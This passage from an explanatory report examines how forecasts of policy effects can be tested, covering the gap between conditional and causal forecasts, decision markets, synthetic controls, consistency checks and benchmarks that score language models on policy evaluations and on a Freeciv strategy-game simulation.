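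Organizers who aim for the threshold can weaken the relationship further. Suppose that in past uprisings, marching was so dangerous that only one sympathizer in ten did it. A march of 3.5% of the population then meant that about 35% sympathized, probably including many soldiers and officials. If a movement holds a safe weekend rally and one sympathizer in four attends, the same turnout means that only 14% sympathize. Chenoweth cautions that the movements in the data were not trying to reach 3.5%. The rule could also help a movement, because people who believe in it may join a cause they would otherwise have considered hopeless. But a government that believes in it may crack down earlier.

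The climate movement Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain in 2018, cited the rule to explain its strategy. It would have needed more than 2 million people there and never came close. The researcher Kyle Matthews criticized the group in 2020 for applying evidence about overthrowing governments, mostly undemocratic ones, to changing policy in a democracy. Supporters of the "No Kings" protests against President Trump also cited the rule in 2025. Organizers estimated that about 7 million people attended that October, or 2% of the US population, while 3.5% would be about 12 million. No movement that openly aimed for the threshold seems to have reached it yet, so the rule remains untested as a strategy.

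## Tests of forecasts about policies that were not adopted

If a movement aims to mobilize 3.5% of the population, reaches that number and wins, nobody will know whether it would have won with a smaller crowd. Forecasts about policies have the same problem. The legislature in the invented state either passes the rent cap or doesn't, so if a forecaster predicts rents under both choices, researchers can check only one of the predictions. But a legislator deciding how to vote needs to know how much rents would differ between the two choices. To test forecasts of that difference, researchers need a substitute for the outcome they can't observe.

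### How a correct conditional forecast can mislead

Suppose the economy is weak before 40% of elections. The challenger wins 80% of the time if the economy is weak and 30% if it isn't. A recession follows 50% of the time if the economy is weak and 10% if it isn't, whoever wins. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 such elections.

| | Challenger wins | Challenger loses |
|---|---|---|
| Weak economy | 320 elections, 160 recessions | 80 elections, 40 recessions |
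| Economy not weak | 180 elections, 18 recessions | 420 elections, 42 recessions |
| Total | 500 elections, 178 recessions (36%) | 500 elections, 82 recessions (16%) |

Recession follows 36% of the challenger's wins and 16% of the losses, although the winner has no effect on the economy. The rates differ because the economy was already weak before 64% of the wins but only 16% of the losses. The conditional forecasts of 36% and 16% are both correct, but the causal forecast is 26% whoever wins. The economy is weak before 40% of elections, and the chance of recession is 50% when it is weak and 10% when it is not (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%).

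A tournament would give a better score to the forecaster who is less useful to voters. Someone who says 36% after a win and 16% after a loss can expect a Brier score of about 0.183. Someone who says 26% in both cases can expect a worse score, about 0.192, even though only the second forecaster has correctly told voters that their choice makes no difference.

A tournament also can't score both halves of a conditional forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* distinguishes accuracy under conditions that can be observed from accuracy under counterfactual ones. It gives the example of the UN climate panel's temperature projections for different levels of air pollution. At most one of these levels will occur, so the projections for the others will never be compared with a result. Similarly, a forecaster who is sure that the legislature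 will reject the rent cap can predict anything about its effects without risking a bad score.

### Causal forecasts from many conditional ones

One proposal is to build a causal forecast out of more detailed conditional forecasts. Let *C* stand for the earlier conditions that affect both the choice and the outcome, and let do(win) mean that someone makes the challenger win and leaves everything before the election unchanged. If *C* includes all such conditions, then

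P(recession | do(win)) = Σ P(recession | win, *C*) × P(*C*)

with the sum running over all the possible conditions. In the example, *C* is the state of the economy, and the formula gives 26%. The conditional forecast of 36% comes from the same detailed forecasts, but it weights them by how often the economy is weak among elections that the challenger wins (64%) instead of among all elections (40%).

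Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 possible combinations, so comparing two choices takes 2,048 conditional forecasts. Making that many would be tedious for people, but a language model could do it in an afternoon.

The conditions are hard to choose and measure. Suppose the forecaster doesn't know the state of the economy and has only an indicator of it that is right 80% of the time. Using the indicator in the formula gives a 32% chance of recession if the challenger wins and 19% if the challenger loses. The false effect shrinks only from about 19 points to about 14. More indicators would help if their errors were independent, but repeating the same questions would not.

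Holding some conditions fixed makes the estimate worse. If a rent cap raises rents for new tenants by discouraging construction, a forecaster who holds the number of new buildings fixed will miss that effect. The forecaster has to know which conditions come before the choice and which result from it, which already means answering much of the causal question. The proposal is still worth trying because it makes forecasters state their assumptions, but nobody seems to have published a test of how well it works. Earlier AI systems were weak on conditional questions, and this would also matter here because the method depends on thousands of such answers.

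Another approach is to choose decisions for which the conditional and causal forecasts should be nearly the same. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* lists four requirements: one person makes the decision, the forecaster has the full context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to reverse. If these hold, the forecaster learns little from the decision itself. A foundation's decision on a grant could meet these requirements, but an election can't, because millions of people decide and the forecaster lacks most of what they know. FutureSearch describes its forecaster as empirically validated, but a good record on ordinary questions would not validate its causal forecasts.

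### Comparisons with people and places that had no policy

The best substitute for seeing what happens both with and without a policy is to assign the policy at random. In 2008 Oregon had more applicants for Medicaid, the public health insurance program, than places, so it held a lottery. Since only chance separated the winners from the losers, the losers' outcomes showed what would have happened to the winners without insurance. This comparison assumes that one person's insurance didn't affect another's outcome. That kind of assumption can fail when people compete for something scarce, as the French job program showed. Governments also rarely use lotteries to decide who is subject to a law.

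In a natural experiment, an accident or an administrative rule determines who is affected by a policy, as when France changed the voting day in some territories but not in others. Suppose the invented state gives rent vouchers to families with incomes below $30,000. Families just below and just above the limit should be very similar, so researchers can compare them, provided they assume that families did not adjust their reported incomes to qualify. The result applies only to families near the limit, so it doesn't show what vouchers would do for the poorest.

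If a whole state adopts a policy, researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of other places chosen so that the average matches the state before the policy. The table gives invented monthly rents in dollars for a state that adopts a rent cap and two states that don't.

| | Two years before | One year before | One year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the cap | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,060 |
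| State A | 900 | 940 | 980 |
| State B | 1,200 | 1,270 | 1,340 |
| Two thirds of A plus one third of B | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,100 |

The weighted average matches the state exactly in both earlier years and then rises to $1,100, so the estimated effect of the cap is −$40. The estimate assumes that nothing else, such as a factory closing, changed rents in that state in the same year, and that the cap had no effect in A and B. If developers moved their projects to A and B and the new buildings lowered rents there, the comparison would understate how much the cap reduced rents in the state. A match over two years could also be a coincidence, so researchers prefer a much longer record.

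These assumptions are harder to defend for longer forecasts and more radical policies. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* cites earlier work showing that counterfactual conclusions often depend on speculative assumptions, and that the most extreme counterfactuals are the most fragile.

Forecasters can predict an effect before the policy starts and later be scored against such estimates, but the estimates also have errors. If the study of the rent cap had a standard error of $20, it would be hard to tell whether a forecast of −$40 or one of −$60 was more accurate.

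### Decision markets

Decision markets are meant to produce causal forecasts before anyone chooses. The economist Robin Hanson proposed opening a separate prediction market for each option. In the invented state, traders could bet in one market on next year's rents if the cap passes, and in another on next year's rents if it fails. The legislature would compare the prices before choosing, and traders in the market for the rejected option would get their money back. Hanson calls government by this method futarchy.

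The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that these markets give conditional forecasts, not causal ones. Suppose traders bet on the risk of nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The price would reflect both the danger of the no-fly zone and the traders' inference from the order that Trump was willing to run other risks. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* makes the same point with a market on a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton became president. In its example, whether Kim Jong-un still led North Korea affected both Clinton's chance of winning and the risk of an attack.

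Letting the market decide doesn't solve the problem. In another of Dynomight's examples, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). A contract on either coin pays $1 if that coin lands heads. When trading ends, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

Coin A is the better choice, but coin B can have the higher price. If traders expect to find out what kind of coin B is before trading ends, they can expect to make money by buying its contracts now at any price below $1. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organizer will flip it, and the traders will collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and they will get a refund.

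*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction market site Manifold, tried this with a real market. Hanson writes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that traders bid coin B far above coin A before the organizer revealed what B was, but that the prices were right by the time trading ended.

Hanson accepts that the bias is real but thinks it is avoidable. It occurs only when the decision depends on information that arrives after traders set prices. Hanson would let people with the decision-maker's information trade in the market, and would announce the decision's timing just before it happens. If the timing is uncertain, the organizer could open a new market at each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options.

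This should work in the election example if the state of the economy becomes public before the last trades. Once everyone knows that the economy is weak, the chance of recession is 50% whoever wins, and prices in both markets should reflect that. But voters may still know things that traders don't, such as whether their own employers are about to lay people off, and the election result would reveal some of that information. Hanson's remedy is therefore better suited to a company board or a government agency than to an election.

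Making some of the choices at random is a more general remedy. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) explains why with the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers the market considers more likely to finish on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert thinks the correct figures are 70% and 80%. The expert can earn money only by correcting A's figure, and only if A is hired. The expert can therefore profit by raising A's figure to 70% and pushing B's below that, which leads the manager to hire the worse developer.

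The manager removes this incentive by giving every option some chance of being chosen and paying more for forecasts about unlikely choices. If *s* is the usual score for a forecast about an option and *d* is the probability that the manager chooses it, the expert receives *s*/*d* if the manager chooses it and nothing otherwise. The expected payment is *d* × *s*/*d* = *s*, so the expert gains nothing by changing *d*. Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring method can guarantee honest forecasts if some option has no chance of being chosen.

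The cost rises as the random choices become rarer. If an option with a 1% chance is chosen, the manager must pay 100 times the usual score, and the worst possible loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. The proof also assumes that experts don't care which option is chosen, but landlords betting on a rent cap would care a great deal.

Dynomight has a related proof that no payment rule works if the organizer always cancels bets below a certain price. The two results are compatible, because both concern options that have no chance of being chosen. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that randomization gets causal estimates only by breaking the connection between prices and decisions. That seems too strong, since an agency that follows the market 95% of the time and picks at random otherwise keeps most of the connection. The objection is more serious for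 major laws, because a legislature would struggle to justify repealing a rent cap to tenants if a random number had decided it.

### Consistency checks

A consistency check requires no outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives the rent cap a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of failing, and so will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it passes and 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it fails. Someone could sell the forecaster both bets for $1.10 and pay out only $1 whatever happened. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book.

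In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against them. The forecasts were substantially inconsistent, especially when the events had more complicated logical relationships. Adding irrelevant details to the questions could make the inconsistency about ten times as large.

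The same approach can reveal mistakes in conditional forecasts. In the election example, the challenger has a 50% chance of winning, so a recession risk of 36% after a win and 16% after a loss implies an overall risk of 26%. If a forecaster gives those two figures but an overall risk of 40%, we know before the election that at least one figure is wrong.

Consistent forecasts aren't necessarily accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.1 and a search tool on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. They generated related questions for each one, such as its opposite, and measured how badly the answers conflicted. Adjusting the probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed every conflict but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts also removed every conflict, but made the score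 4.0% worse. They also trained a model to use both the probabilities and the reasoning behind them. This improved the score by 9.3% and removed most of the inconsistency, but without the reasoning the improvement was only 2.7%.

Consistency doesn't show that a forecaster is right about causes either. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the challenger's policies cause recessions could give the same three figures (36%, 16% and 26%) as one who knows that the winner has no effect on whether there is a recession.

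Researchers can also grade the explanation instead of the forecast. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, collected 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. GPT-5.4 judged whether each model's answers kept to the premise, covered the main mechanisms and connected causes to their effects. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 64.6%. Its score for causal links was 73% on science and technology questions but 57% on history and society questions.

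This test measures how well a model explains its reasoning. The judge accepted a causal link if the answer stated it clearly, whether or not it was true. A clear but false account of how a rent cap affects construction could therefore get a good grade.

### Forty published policy evaluations

Tests based on finished studies at least have answers grounded in data. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) used 40 policy evaluations from 11 countries, including those of New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase and Australia's gun buyback. Each came from a peer-reviewed study that used a randomized trial, a natural experiment or a similar method. The paper tested four models on each case, with five versions of the prompt and ten repetitions of each, for 8,000 trials.

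The models were right 79.6% of the time. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine, who did not have the answers, were right 63–65% of the time. The models' accuracy depended heavily on the question format. In 14 cases, the question was whether a policy had a particular effect, yes or no, and the models were right 98.7% of the time. In the other 26, the question was whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy. The models were right on 69.3% of these directional questions.

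| Model | Directional questions | Directional, counter-intuitive cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | 73.5% | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 64.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 67.6% |

The yes-or-no result is very weak evidence of forecasting ability because, according to He's list of cases, the correct answer to all fourteen questions was no, so always answering no would have scored 100%. On the directional questions, the correct answer was "decrease" in 14 cases and "increase" in 12, so always answering "decrease" would have scored 54%, slightly better than GPT-4.1. GPT-5.2's 94% is much more impressive, since no such shortcut comes close to it.

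He also classified the cases by whether an informed layperson would expect the result, and concluded that this intuitiveness was the dominant factor in the models' accuracy. The accuracy figures don't clearly support this. On directional questions, the models were right 68.2% of the time for obvious cases, 72.9% for ambiguous ones and 69.0% for counter-intuitive ones. About two thirds of the variance in He's statistical model came from differences between cases, but cases can be hard for many reasons other than being counter-intuitive. A narrower claim is better supported, that telling the models to think step by step helps less on counter-intuitive cases. It raised accuracy by 13.8 points on those cases, compared with 26.7 points on obvious ones.

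Small changes to the prompt had large effects. On the directional questions, step-by-step instructions raised accuracy from 72% to 93%. Telling the model it was an experienced econometrician lowered it to 53%, and mentioning analysts who thought the policy had no effect lowered it to 34%. An official who mentioned a skeptical colleague could therefore get much worse advice.

Some of the errors may come from the wording of the questions. One case is a study of Israeli daycare centers, where parents came late more often after the centers introduced a fine for late pickups. The answer scored as correct is that lateness would have decreased without the fine, meaning it would have been lower than it actually was. But lateness would probably have stayed at its earlier level, so "no significant change" is also a reasonable answer. The models got this case right only 39% of the time.

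Similarly, when the correct answer was "increase", 72% of the errors were "decrease", as if the model had given the policy's effect instead of the effect of its absence. If such mix-ups were common, they would help explain why the models did no better on the obvious cases than on the counter-intuitive ones. The scores may therefore understate the models' knowledge of these policies.

The test probably overstates how well the models would predict a new policy. The studies appeared between 1990 and 2020, before the models were trained, and He deliberately chose cases prominent enough to be in the training data. He found no relationship between how often other researchers had cited a study and how accurate the models were, and takes this as evidence that the models weren't just recalling famous results. But if all 40 cases were in the training data, the models may have recalled even the least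 cited results. Vivalt's forecasts of unpublished results are better evidence of prediction.

### IARPA's counterfactual forecasting program

A simulated world can provide the second history directly. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organization, used this idea in a program called FOCUS. It planned to start the program in July 2018, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA*. Analysts often review a failure and conclude that a different method would have prevented it. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that hardly anyone had measured whether such conclusions were accurate, even though they often become standard practice.

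Hundreds of people therefore made predictions about complex simulations, where the organizers could find out what would have happened. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team with some of their superforecasters. IARPA credits the program with improving analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no figures.

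FOCUS addressed a harder question than the effect of an intervention, because a counterfactual must also account for what actually happened. In the earlier advertising example, late advertising raises the Tenants' Party's chance of winning a promising race from 80% to 85%. Suppose the party didn't advertise in one of these races and lost. If advertising never turns a win into a loss, it would have changed the result in 5 of every 20 such defeats, or 25%. If it instead turns 10% of races from losses into wins and 5% from wins into losses, the chance of winning still rises from 80% to 85%, but advertising would have reversed 10 of every 20 such defeats, or 50%.

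Even a perfect experiment on thousands of races couldn't show which figure is correct, because nobody can observe the same race both with and without advertising. In a simulation, researchers can rerun a race with the same random events and change only the advertising.

### Replaying a strategy game

*ForecastBench-Sim* uses the same idea to test AI systems. It is set in Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilizations build cities, develop technologies and fight wars over hundreds of turns. A forecaster gets a report on the game at turn 60, with tables, maps and a history of events, and answers questions about turns 90 to 270. One question is whether a civilization called Komi, which has 19 cities, will have more than 25 at turn 240.

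To test causal forecasts, the researchers copied the saved game, changed one thing and let the game continue. In one test they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in the other they added 500 gold to its treasury. They asked each model for a forecast twice, once without being told about the change and once with a description of it, and compared both forecasts with what happened in the altered game. All nine models in the main comparison did better when they knew about the change, with Brier scores improving by 0.029–0.057 for the republic and by 0.013–0.062 for the gold.

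A separate test with Claude Opus 4.5 seems to contradict this. Its Brier score was 0.169 for ordinary forecasts and 0.165 when the question included a placebo, a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the real switch to a republic, its score was much worse, at 0.360. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if".

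Both results can be true because they come from different comparisons. Suppose a model gives a civilization a 20% chance of having more than 1,000 gold at turn 150. In the original game, the civilization doesn't reach 1,000, so the forecast scores 0.04. In the altered game, the republic takes it past 1,000, so the same forecast would score 0.64. Given information about the republic, the model raises its forecast to 40% and scores 0.36. The information improves the score for the altered game by 0.28, but the score is still far worse than the 0.04 for the original game because the model raised its forecast too little.

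This explanation assumes that the researchers scored the placebo on the unaltered game, the natural choice for a condition that changes nothing. Opus 4.5 also wasn't one of the nine models with reported gains, so it may simply have handled the republic badly.

The gains don't directly measure how well the models estimate effects. If the civilization would have passed 1,000 gold with or without the republic, the true effect is zero. A model that raised its forecast from 20% to 40% because of the republic would be wrong about the effect but still get the same gain of 0.28. A better test would run both versions of the game many times with different random events, then compare the predicted difference with the actual one. The researchers suggest repeated runs as a future improvement. They would need many, because the difference between two frequencies near 50% has a standard error of about 7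 percentage points with 100 runs of each version and about 2 points with 1,000.

The models were also poor at predicting the unaltered game. The nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 for turn 90 but 0.287 for turn 210, worse than the 0.25 for always predicting 50%. The models made very few errors on questions about the current state of the game, so misreading the reports wasn't the main problem.

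The models' worst errors involved disasters. For questions about quantities, each model gave a range of values, including one that the result should fall below only 10% of the time. About half of the treasuries at turns 240 to 270 fell below that value. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models gave worse forecasts of this kind when a quantity grew faster and faster but could suddenly collapse. This is a serious weakness for policy advice, because a government considering a risky policy needs to know how bad the results could be.

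### From a game to politics

Across 30 models, Brier scores for forecasts in Freeciv had a correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's questions about real data. But that correlation is for ordinary forecasts, and no one has shown that models that are better at predicting the effects of interventions in the game are also better at this in politics.

The researchers warn that the skill may not transfer to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries. The game's rules never change, and its computer-controlled civilizations follow fixed programs. A model could learn how they respond to a republic and predict the same response next time, but human opponents can respond in new ways. After the invented state passes its rent cap, landlords might pay for a campaign to repeal it, turn their apartments into hotels, or back the Greens to split the vote. As in the Lucas critique, records of how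 landlords behaved before the cap might be a poor guide to how they behave after it.

The game can still expose failures. If a model confuses conditional and causal forecasts even when the rules are fixed and it has the relevant facts, there is little reason to trust its forecasts about a real legislature. Passing the test would be weaker evidence, because the game doesn't include the kind of adaptation that makes politics difficult to forecast.

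A version with human players would be closer to politics. Researchers could have several groups of people continue from the same saved game, half with the intervention and half without, as in the music market, where several groups started from the same point. They would need many groups because people who had played one version would remember it when playing the other.
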